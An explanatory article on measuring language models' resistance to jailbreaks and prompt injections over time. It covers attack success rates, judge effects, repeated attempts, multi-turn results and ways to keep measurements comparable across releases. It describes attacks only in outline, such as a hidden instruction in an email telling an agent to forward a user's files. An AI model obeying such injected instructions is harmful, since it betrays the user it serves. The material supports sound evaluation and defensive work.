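# Tracking adversarial robustness over time to detect decline

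## What adversarial robustness is, and three reasons a measured score can fall

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Testers measure ordinary accuracy on inputs that were not chosen to mislead the model, so a model can be accurate on everyday inputs and still fail on most of the inputs an attacker prepares. A new version of a model can also match its predecessor on every ordinary test but resist attacks less well. Developers and outside evaluators therefore measure robustness separately, and measure it again as the model changes.

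Some of the best-known early examples come from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a picture too slightly for anyone to see, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave it. Szegedy and other colleagues had discovered this weakness shortly before, and the 2014 paper offered an explanation. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, shifting every input by a tiny amount ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with n however small ε is. A picture has many inputs, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. On handwritten digits, a network that misread about 1% of ordinary test images misread 89.4% of altered ones. After training that included altered images, the same kind of network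 misread 17.9% of altered test images.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attack success rate

Language models have a similar weakness. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime, but a model that refuses the plain request may comply when a user recasts it as a scene in a role-play. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help or content that it would normally refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 hazardous requests to eight systems, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Across all the systems, 11.08% of responses were unsafe when the requests were plain and 18.65% when they were rewritten.

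The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect what the model does. Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, to summarise the morning's messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent receives the user's request and the hidden instruction as one stream of text, and it may obey both. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this form indirect prompt injection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also uses the name agent hijacking, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) traces the problem to the lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

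Testers count how many attacks succeed against a model, because tracking only whether it can be broken at all is not useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the differences did not follow capability in any uniform way.

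Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that succeed under a stated criterion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that although the name suggests a share of attacks, the published figure is usually the share of harmful requests on which the attacker got what they wanted, sometimes after many tries. A fall in robustness shows up as a rise in ASR.

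The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the model under test, usually by using the model's responses. An attack reused unchanged from an earlier study is not adaptive, and it will often understate what a determined attacker could do. There was a hint of this in the digit experiments, where the original network misread 89.4% of the images that the researchers had altered to fool it, but only 40.9% of the images they had altered to fool its adversarially trained counterpart.

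### What a score depends on

An ASR looks like a property of a model. It is the joint product of four things, each as it stood on the day of the test:

- the model, including any filters that the provider runs around it
- the attacks, meaning which families the testers used and how much effort they put into fitting them to the model
- the judge, and the criterion that the judge applies
- the test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed per request, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text) and the temperature (a control on how random the model's replies are).

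The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, because most jailbreak techniques have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that ASR varies substantially with these settings, so two testers who use an attack of the same name may be running attacks of quite different strength. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that repeatedly rewrote a harmful request. Against Vicuna, a small open-weight model, it succeeded on 64% of requests when it could run five searches in parallel and on 16% with a single search.

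### Three reasons for a fall

A measured score can worsen because the model became weaker, because the attacks became stronger, or because the judge or the settings changed. As a rough analogy, recorded break-ins on a street may rise because the locks have worn, because burglars have better tools, or because the police now count a scratched door as a break-in. A locksmith's test may also find more failures because the locksmith now tries each lock for ten minutes instead of one.

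The reason most people have in mind is that the model has become weaker. Suppose a developer retrains a customer-service assistant after complaints that it turns away harmless questions. The new version refuses fewer requests of every kind, and it answers a role-play request that the old version declined. If the attacks, judge and settings are unchanged, the higher ASR reflects a regression, a worsening of robustness from one version or date to a later one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a regression at a point release, where ASR rose from 2.72% to 8.19%.

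Stronger attacks can produce a much larger jump in the attack success rate with no change in the model. CAISI tested agents built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. This version resisted existing hijacking attacks significantly better than the previous one, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using some of a set of simulated office tasks for development and the rest for measurement. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments they weren't designed for.

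The model was the same throughout, so the move from 11% to 81% was not a decline in the model. But people who rely on an unchanged model are in more danger once attackers have found a better method, and the higher figure is the better guide to how exposed they are. It doesn't show whether the developer's latest version was less robust than the one before.

Changes in the judge are easier to miss. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. One kind translated harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data. Under a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. Under a language-model judge that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was, it succeeded in 4 of 150, or 2.7%. Much of the gap came from responses that merely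 translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker. Vicuna did this in 31 of its 50 final responses. The study is small and nobody has independently validated the second judge in this setting, so neither number should be taken as the true rate, but the gap shows how much the choice of judge can change a measured score.

A criterion can also change within a single research project. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations (2026)*, a study of successive models in Google's Gemma family, first reported the share of responses that were not refusals as its ASR. The revised version counts only responses that are also harmful. The first Gemma model's ASR is 59.4% under the old criterion and 21.3% under the new one. Anyone who compared an old figure with a later one under the new criterion would mistake the change in criterion for a large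 improvement in robustness.

Even a judge that nobody has touched can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge correctly flags some share of the real successes (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some share of the failures (its false positive rate, FPR). The ASR that a tester should then expect is

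ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for one system (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) and 60% for the other (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30), because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on them. Two versions of one model can differ in the same way. If the newer version declines requests in an unfamiliar style, an old judge may mistake its refusals for compliance. Similar errors have occurred across models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that error on other models.

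The number of attempts is probably the most important setting. A language model's replies vary from one try to the next, so an attacker who can retry is more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, even though each attempt is no more effective than the first. When CAISI repeated each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a bigger effect without using any jailbreak. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, gave no successful answer to any of 50 plainly worded harmful requests when it had one try at each. With 100 tries at each, their stricter judge found at least one success on half of the requests. The researchers also read the answers informally themselves and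 put the share at about 42%.

These changes can happen at once and hide one another's effects. A developer may release a weaker model in the same month that its testers adopt a stricter definition of success, and the published ASR will hardly change. To separate the causes, testers have to hold some of the four things constant between dates, for example by rerunning a fixed set of old attacks.

### Releases, snapshots and silent updates

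Holding the model constant also takes some care, because one name can refer to different models on different days. A new release is a version that the developer announces under its own name or number. A dated snapshot is a copy that the developer fixes and labels with that day's date, so that customers can keep using it after newer versions appear. Many providers also offer a general name that points to whichever version is newest. A silent update is a change to a served model that the provider doesn't tell users about.

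*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested three dated snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5: gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The general name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 until 16 February 2024 and to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 afterwards. A tester who sent the same attacks to gpt-3.5-turbo in January and March 2024 was therefore testing two different models, and could not tell this from a log that recorded only the general name. Liu and colleagues call the step from one snapshot to the next an upgrade and a smaller change within a version an update. They write that OpenAI emails users about updates, but that some arrive without notice.

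The dated snapshot is the most useful of these names for tracking robustness. If its ASR rises, the first things to suspect are changes in the attacks, the judge or the settings. This assumes the provider hasn't changed the snapshot or the filters around it, which an outside tester usually can't check. Testers who run a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines don't have this problem.

### Why one evaluation cannot show a decline

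Suppose a careful evaluation finds an ASR of 12%. That figure measures how often certain attacks succeeded according to a certain judge, and it may be worrying or reassuring in itself. Detecting a decline also requires an earlier measurement to compare it with. A figure that another group published for an older version is rarely comparable, since that group probably used different attacks, a different judge and different settings.

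A single evaluation also gives no estimate of normal variation, meaning how much the result would change if the testers repeated the whole exercise on the same model. This variation can be large. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* ran its automated attack search three times on each model, and the ASR for Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% even though the model had not changed. A team that happened to get the low result in spring and the high one in autumn would have reported that the ASR had tripled. The three runs on Gemma 3 lay within 2.3 percentage points of each other, so testers cannot safely use one model's variation as an estimate for another's.

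Many studies give no such estimate. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full experiment once, so they claim no statistical significance for the differences they observed. A second evaluation at a later date would allow a comparison over time, but with only one run at each date, a ten-point gap could reflect either a decline or chance.

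## The measures that can be tracked

To compare robustness at two dates, testers need a measure that they compute the same way both times. Several measures are in use, and one can improve while another gets worse on the same results. Most are proportions, so the choice of denominator matters.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Research on classifiers usually reports robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model still handles correctly. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their robust score for jailbreaks is the share of jailbreak prompts that the model rejects. A decline appears as a fall in the score. If testers count every attacked input once, and each attack either succeeds or fails, robust accuracy is 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR).

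The ASR can be calculated in two ways when a model also gets some ordinary inputs wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, but only 60 after an attack. The attack caused 30 of the 40 errors, and the other 10 were there already. A tester could report an ASR of 40% (all errors, out of 100 images) or 33% (new errors, out of the 90 images the classifier had labelled correctly). The MLCommons benchmark counts every unsafe response under attack, including responses to requests that the system would have answered unsafely without the attack. Maple and colleagues therefore read the ASR together with the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests. A rise in the ASR may mean that the new version handles plain requests worse but resists attacks about as well as before.

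Testers also have to choose between counting attempts and counting requests. If they try ten harmful requests ten times each and 20 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 20%. The attacker succeeds on only 20% of requests if all the successes fall on two of them, but on every request if each has two successes. A new release could move from the first pattern to the second without changing the ASR per attempt.

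The gap between the ASR per attempt and the share of requests broken grows when testers stop attacking a request as soon as it breaks, because most attempts then go to the hardest requests, which lowers the ASR per attempt. If one request breaks on the first try and another survives 99 tries, the ASR per attempt is 1%, but half of the requests broke. Published figures use both kinds of count. Anthropic, for example, tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and computed the ASR as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. Counting environments in which at least one attempt succeeded would normally give a higher figure. Either count can be tracked over time, as long as testers use the same one throughout.

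Even with a fixed denominator, an ASR records only the replies a model happened to give. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, also looked at the replies it might have given. For each request they took the 100 likeliest opening tokens (words or fragments of words), sampled 100 continuations of each, and recorded how often these were harmful. Averaging these rates, weighted by the model's own probabilities, approximates the expected ASR, while an unweighted average counts every opening equally and so describes how much risk lies among the alternatives. The unweighted average could rise from one version to the next while the ASR stays the same. That might be an early sign of weakness, although nobody has shown that it predicts a later rise in ASR. The method takes 10,000 continuations per request and needs access to token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models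 best.

### The performance drop rate

Some researchers measure how much of a model's ordinary performance an attack removes. The performance drop rate (PDR), which Liu and colleagues use alongside their other scores, is

PDR = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

The clean score is the model's result on unattacked inputs. For jailbreaks, it is the share of plainly worded forbidden questions that the model declines. A rise in the performance drop rate (PDR) suggests a decline in robustness.

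The PDR can improve even when a model gets worse on both clean and attacked inputs. Suppose the clean score falls from 90% to 60% and the attacked score falls from 60% to 45%. The PDR then drops from 33% to 25%, which looks like progress. Something like this happened with Llama-13B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Meta. In tests without worked examples in the prompt, Liu and colleagues found that the upgraded versions had lower attacked scores but better PDRs, which is possible only if the clean scores fell by a larger proportion.

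PDR can also be small when a model's scores have fallen sharply over time. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the first of four GPT-4 snapshots scored 0.871 on clean inputs and 0.877 on attacked ones. The last scored 0.685 and 0.652. Its PDR is under 5%, but its attacked score is more than 22 points lower than the first snapshot's.

Measuring the loss in percentage points doesn't solve the problem. In a sentiment task, one GPT-3.5 snapshot scored 0.874 on clean inputs and 0.556 under attack, and the next scored 0.189 and 0.038. The loss shrank from about 32 points to 15, while the PDR rose from 36% to 80%. The first change looks like a large improvement and the second like a large decline, but the later snapshot had almost stopped doing the task as specified. Liu and colleagues conclude that the PDR cannot be the only metric. It should be published with both scores.

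### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses a difference in points. Its Resilience Gap is

Resilience Gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

where NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of responses that do not break the benchmark's safety standard. Here "baseline" means the plain version of each request, not an earlier date. The overall rates of 11.08% unsafe at baseline and 18.65% under attack give an average gap of 7.57 points. A widening gap between releases suggests a decline.

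The gap shares a weakness with the PDR. If a new version gives more unsafe answers to plain requests and the same number under attack, its gap narrows. It can even fall below zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, three of the five large systems tested, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the same requests in plain form. Maple and colleagues offer several possible causes, and their data can't separate them:

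- The system may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it.
- The system may have failed to decode or follow the disguised request, and so given a harmless reply.
- The judge may have failed to understand a disguised reply.
- The way the software sampled replies may have played a part.

These causes have different implications for the next release. If a system is safe because it can't follow a disguised request, a more capable successor might understand the request and comply, and the ASR would rise even though nobody had weakened the safety training. A system that refuses anything in the style of a jailbreak may also refuse harmless requests. Testers could check for this by applying the same transformations to harmless requests.

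The average also depends heavily on which systems are in it. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. The gap for text systems was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn that the fall to 7.57 is not evidence that models became safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. They also advise against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, because the judge makes too many errors.

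MLCommons also converts the rates into grades. It divides each system's unsafe-response rate by that of a fixed reference system and grades any ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 as "Good". These grades are convenient for buyers but too coarse for tracking, because a system's rate could grow to more than two and a half times its original level, from 0.55 to 1.45 times the reference rate, without changing its grade.

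### Attack success rate at k attempts

Attack success rate (ASR) at k is the share of attacked requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It never falls as k grows. If robustness declines, ASR rises at the same k.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be higher, at about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

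The most likely explanation is that some requests are far easier to break than others. If 63% of them had about a 7.5% chance of being broken at each attempt, and the other 37% could never be broken, the success rates would be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Real requests presumably don't fall into two groups, and other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well. The attempts may not have been independent either, since a hundred variations on one idea can all fail for the same reason. But the shortfall shows that the single-attempt rate cannot be extrapolated as though all requests were equally easy to break.

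Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, extend the formula for independent attempts to requests that differ in difficulty. If s is the probability that one reply to a particular request is safe, then

ASR at k = 1 − E[s^k]

where E denotes the average over requests. As k becomes large, the share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−ν) × e^(−μk). The constant μ depends on the safest requests in the set. If some of them are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the unbroken share shrinks slowly, as a power of k. If even the safest have some fixed chance of failing, μ is positive and the unbroken share shrinks exponentially. The other constant, ν, is small when many requests lie near the safest end. In the experiments, automated attacks produced the fast pattern on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight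 model, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slow one.

This matters for tracking because a model can weaken in two ways. In the imaginary mixture, if the vulnerable requests become twice as easy to break, ASR at 1 doubles to 9.4% and ASR at 100 stays at 63%. If the vulnerable group grows from 63% to 80% of requests but each becomes slightly harder to break, ASR at 1 can stay at 4.7% while ASR at 100 rises to 80%. Testers who record only one value of k will miss one of these kinds of decline.

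Larger values of k also make differences easier to see when attack success rates are low. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, the rate fell between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from 0.5% to 0.2% at one attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15. The proportional change is similar, but a gap of 3.5 percentage points takes far fewer test cases to confirm than a gap of 0.3. A large k is useless once nearly every request breaks, because the rate can hardly rise any further.

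Each of these figures depends on the setting in which it was measured. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Another VentureBeat article attributes the three Opus 4.5 figures to coding environments, but The Decoder attributes them to the Gray Swan benchmark. Someone who accepted the coding label and compared the 63% for Opus 4.5 with the 0% for Opus 4.6 would report an enormous improvement that might only reflect a mislabelled setting.

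### Single-turn and multi-turn rates

A single-turn test sends one prompt and judges one reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation, rewording refused requests or leading up to them gradually. In the Cisco study *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both tests on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and the models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table gives some of the results. The single-turn figure for Nova 2 Lite is calculated from its multi-turn figure and the gap stated in the study.

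| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The ranking changes a good deal between single prompts and conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are almost level on single prompts, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite has the lowest ASR of all 15 models and Grok has the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about half a point on single prompts and by more than 13 points in conversations. The two tests use different attacks, so the gap between a model's two rates isn't purely the effect of extra turns, and Conley and Chang present their comparison as descriptive, not causal. It is still good evidence that neither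 rate can substitute for the other. A developer that tracks only single-turn ASR could release a version that is much weaker in conversation and see no change in that rate.

The two Grok rows differ only in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. With it on, the multi-turn ASR was 44.83 points lower. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Attacks within a conversation may succeed or fail together, but even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per model counted only once, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. If a provider switched the default mode between two test dates, a tester who didn't record the mode would see a large change in robustness under the same model name.

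An average over attack strategies can mislead in a similar way. For each of the five strategy families that Conley and Chang analysed, the average ASR across models was about 20% to 30%, but the most and least exposed models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. A model might become more resistant to one family and less resistant to another, and this change would be visible only in separate figures for each family.

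### Effort to the first universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, under a stated cut-off. For models with strong safeguards, the ASR of known attacks may be close to zero at every date, and testers then need to know how hard it is to find an attack that works. They can measure this in three ways:

- time to the first universal jailbreak, in hours of work by people of a stated level of skill
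- cost, meaning what the attacker spends on labour, computing and access to the model
- effort, in attempts or queries sent to the model.

A decline appears as a fall in any of these. Developers and outside evaluators have published a few such figures.

The definition of a universal attack has to state how many test requests the attack must work on. Otherwise, an attack that works on five of ten might count as universal in one exercise and not in the next. Testers also need to say how they will record a test in which nobody succeeds. If a team gives up after 40 hours, it has shown only that success takes longer than 40 hours.

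The number of teams searching also affects how long a break takes. Suppose teams work independently, and each takes 100 hours on average to break a given model, with the same chance of success in every hour. The first of ten teams will then succeed after about ten hours, but the expected total effort is still 100 team-hours, so total effort is a safer measure to track than elapsed time. Experience is harder to correct for. A team that broke the previous version already knows what to try, so it may break the new one faster even if the new one is stronger. Each exercise also yields only one observation, which depends heavily on luck, so a fall from 60 hours to 30 is weak evidence of decline on its own.

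### Newly broken and newly resisted requests

All the measures so far describe one version at a time, and testers look for change by subtracting one version's figure from another's. This can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an old version fails on 20 of 200 attacked requests. The new version resists 12 of those 20 but fails on 12 others that the old version resisted. The ASR is 10% both times, even though the outcome changed for 24 requests and the new version has 12 weaknesses that the old one did not.

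If the same requests and attacks run against both versions, testers can count the two groups separately. Let b be the share of requests that are newly broken and r the share that are newly resisted. Then

change in ASR = b − r

total share that changed = b + r

In the example, b and r are both 6%, so the ASR is unchanged even though 12% of requests have a different outcome. Researchers who study classifier updates use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a newly broken request is the equivalent for attacks. Counting newly broken requests is useful because users build on what a model already does well. A company may have tested its application against a particular attack and relied on the model to resist it. If that attack starts to work, the model's improvement against other attacks doesn't make up for it.

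Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a general version of the total. Their drift statistic is the probability that two consecutive versions of a system treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. A tester estimates D on a set of requests that stays the same from version to version. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment with the statistic. Abbas and colleagues intend D to identify the requests that need inspection, and they point out that a high D is not in itself a failure, because an update may change outcomes for the better. They also note that D misses any change within one type of outcome. For example, it does not count a change from a vague answer to a dangerously detailed one.

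Because replies vary randomly, some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed. If an attack on a request succeeds with probability p at each try, two tries on an unchanged model will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a request that breaks half the time. Testers can correct for this by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs, since only flips beyond that number point to a change in the model. They can also try each request several times at each date and compare its success rates instead of single outcomes.

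### Results by category of harm

A gain on one kind of harm can also cancel a loss on another. An overall ASR gives a newly successful attack the same weight whether it concerns defamation or weapons, though few people would treat the two as interchangeable. Maple and colleagues publish their rates by hazard, pooled over all eight systems. The table shows five of the eleven categories.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
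|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The largest gaps are in the two categories where systems were safest on plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that systems refuse these requests most reliably when they recognise them, so a jailbreak has the most refusal behaviour to get around. A category that starts at 20% also has less room to get worse. This means that a good record on plain requests about weapons does little to predict how systems will handle those requests under attack. It also means that the average gap of 7.57 points describes neither the weapons category nor the sexual content category.

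Splitting results by category makes the samples smaller. Each category has 24 requests, which makes 192 plain responses from eight systems, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses. One more would have raised the rate by a third. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn data, most combinations of a model and a category contain five attacks, so the ASR can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. With many categories, a few will also look worse by chance at every release. Category results are therefore more useful for deciding where to test again than for proving a decline, unless testers collect far more attacks for the categories they care about most.

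The overall ASR can also mislead when the mix of categories changes. If a tester includes more intellectual property requests at the second date, the overall ASR will probably rise even if the ASR within each category stays the same. Giving each category a fixed weight prevents this.

### Area under time

Researchers have long had to measure malware detectors' performance over time, because detectors learn from old programs and then have to classify new ones, some of which attackers have altered to look harmless. For instance, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) evaluated Android malware detectors over a 30-month test period, once on ordinary programs and once on attacked ones.

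A common summary of such a series is the area under time, the average height of the line that joins the scores. For N equally spaced tests with scores f(1) to f(N), it is

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

If f is robust accuracy, a higher area is better and the maximum is 1. The area is useful for comparing two products over the same period, because a model whose robustness starts high but collapses within months will score lower than one that stays robust throughout.

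The area is a poor way to detect decline, though, because it ignores the direction of change. If one model's robust accuracy over five quarterly tests is 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and another's is the same scores in reverse, both have an area of 0.70, even though the first has lost nearly half of its robustness and may be getting worse. After a long run of high scores, a sharp fall at the latest test also barely changes the area. Reports that use the area should therefore include the latest score and the slope as well. If the tests are unevenly spaced, each segment should be weighted by its length in time, or many tests in one month will dominate the result for the year.

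### Refusals of harmless requests and missing responses

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Every measure of resistance to jailbreaks can therefore improve because the model has become less useful, so testers also need to track the share of harmless requests it refuses. Along with ordinary requests, the test set should include harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a novelist's question about a crime or a harmless request inside a role-play, because an overcautious model will refuse these first.

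Liu and colleagues found that, of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots, the November 2023 version (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) resisted jailbreaks best. But it scored 0.189 on clean inputs in the sentiment task and often ignored the prompt's answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems in that release harmed its performance elsewhere, but OpenAI had not described the effects of those systems, and they could not test the idea. If jailbreak resistance were the only measure tracked, this snapshot would look like the best of the series and its replacement would look like a decline.

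The reverse can also happen, as it did when the developer of the customer-service assistant retrained it to refuse fewer harmless questions. Tracking both rates lets a developer distinguish this case from a rise in ASR that brought no gain in usefulness, which would call for a different response.

Missing responses need a separate count. Some attempts return an error, an empty reply or a message from a filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed in March. In June, 200 attacks return nothing because of a technical fault, and 80 of the remaining 800 succeed. If the tester counts the missing responses as failed attacks, the ASR appears to improve from 10% to 8%. If the tester leaves them out, it stays at 10%. Leaving them out is right for a random fault, but a safety filter is a real defence, and excluding the attacks it blocks would make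 the system look weaker than it is. Timeouts are harder to handle because a successful attack may produce a long reply, and long replies time out more often.

A workable record gives the shares of successful attacks, refusals, other harmless replies, and missing responses for each date, and marks blocks by a filter separately where the tester can identify them. If the attack success rate falls and the share of missing responses rises by the same amount, the tester should check the software before concluding that robustness has improved.

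## Keeping measurements from different dates comparable

If testers reuse the attacks from an old release on a new one, and keep the judge and settings the same, a change in the attack success rate (ASR) comes from the model. But attacks can become less effective over time. When Maple and colleagues built the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark from published techniques, they could not always reproduce the originally reported success rates. One reason they suggest is that newer models are less susceptible to attacks that are several years old. A fixed set of such attacks could give a low and steady ASR for years while real attackers use other methods.

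Developers may also train on a fixed set of prompts, either deliberately or because the prompts have leaked into the training data. The model then refuses those prompts but may not resist other attacks. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly for this reason, and it withholds the details of its judge so that nobody can tune a system to score well on it. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a provider hosts the model, because the tester has to send the provider every prompt. This is one reason the benchmark has so far covered only open-weight models.

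The alternative is to refresh the attacks, and *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes one way to do so. Existing attack programs are run against a few development models to produce a pool of candidate prompts, and a selection algorithm picks an effective subset. Repeating the process gives a new edition of the test. Within an edition, every model faces the same prompts, so the comparison is fair. The prompts also worked on 13 models that were not used to create them. But new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a change in score between editions is weak evidence that a model's robustness has changed.

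Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mistakes to a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under the old one. A larger trial would not help, because the two rates measure different things.

### Running old and new attacks on both models

Testers can get around the dilemma by keeping both kinds of attack and paying for some extra runs:

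1. Choose an anchor set, a fixed set of attacks, and rerun it unchanged at every date.
2. At each date, add a set of current attacks, including adaptive ones that the testers fit to the model with a stated budget of time and queries.
3. Run the old and the new attacks on both the old and the new model, with the same judge and settings throughout.
4. Publish all four rates.

Here is an invented example.

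| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 16% |
| New model | 6% | 18% |

Someone who tested each model only with the attacks of its day would report that the ASR rose 8 points, from 10% to 18%. Stronger attacks account for 6 of those points, because the unchanged old model's ASR rises from 10% to 16% when it faces the new attacks. The other 2 points come from the new model, which is weaker than the old one against the new attacks. A tester who used only the old attacks would have seen the ASR fall from 10% to 6% and reported an improvement. The new model does resist the old attacks better, perhaps because its developer trained it on them.

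The split depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the attacks first. Changing the model first gives −4 points for the model and +12 for the attacks, which also adds up to 8. The two splits differ because the new attacks raise the new model's ASR by more than the old model's. The split into +6 for the attacks and +2 for the model is usually more useful, because it shows whether a customer who upgrades today and faces today's attacks will be better or worse off. Averaging the two splits would give +9 for the attacks and −1 for the model, which would hide the regression.

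To run a new adaptive attack on the old model, testers should repeat the search against that model with the same budget. If they only replay the prompts they found against the new model, the comparison will be unfair to the new model, because those prompts were made to fit it. For the same reason, MLCommons normally excludes from the benchmark any model that helped build its attacks. After the run, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eight systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one attack. They kept it in the benchmark and warned that its measured loss of safety under attack might be too high.

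How well replayed prompts carry over from one model to another depends on how similar the models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open-weight models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. When two models were very similar, a prompt's strong success on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. When they were less similar, it was only sometimes a good predictor.

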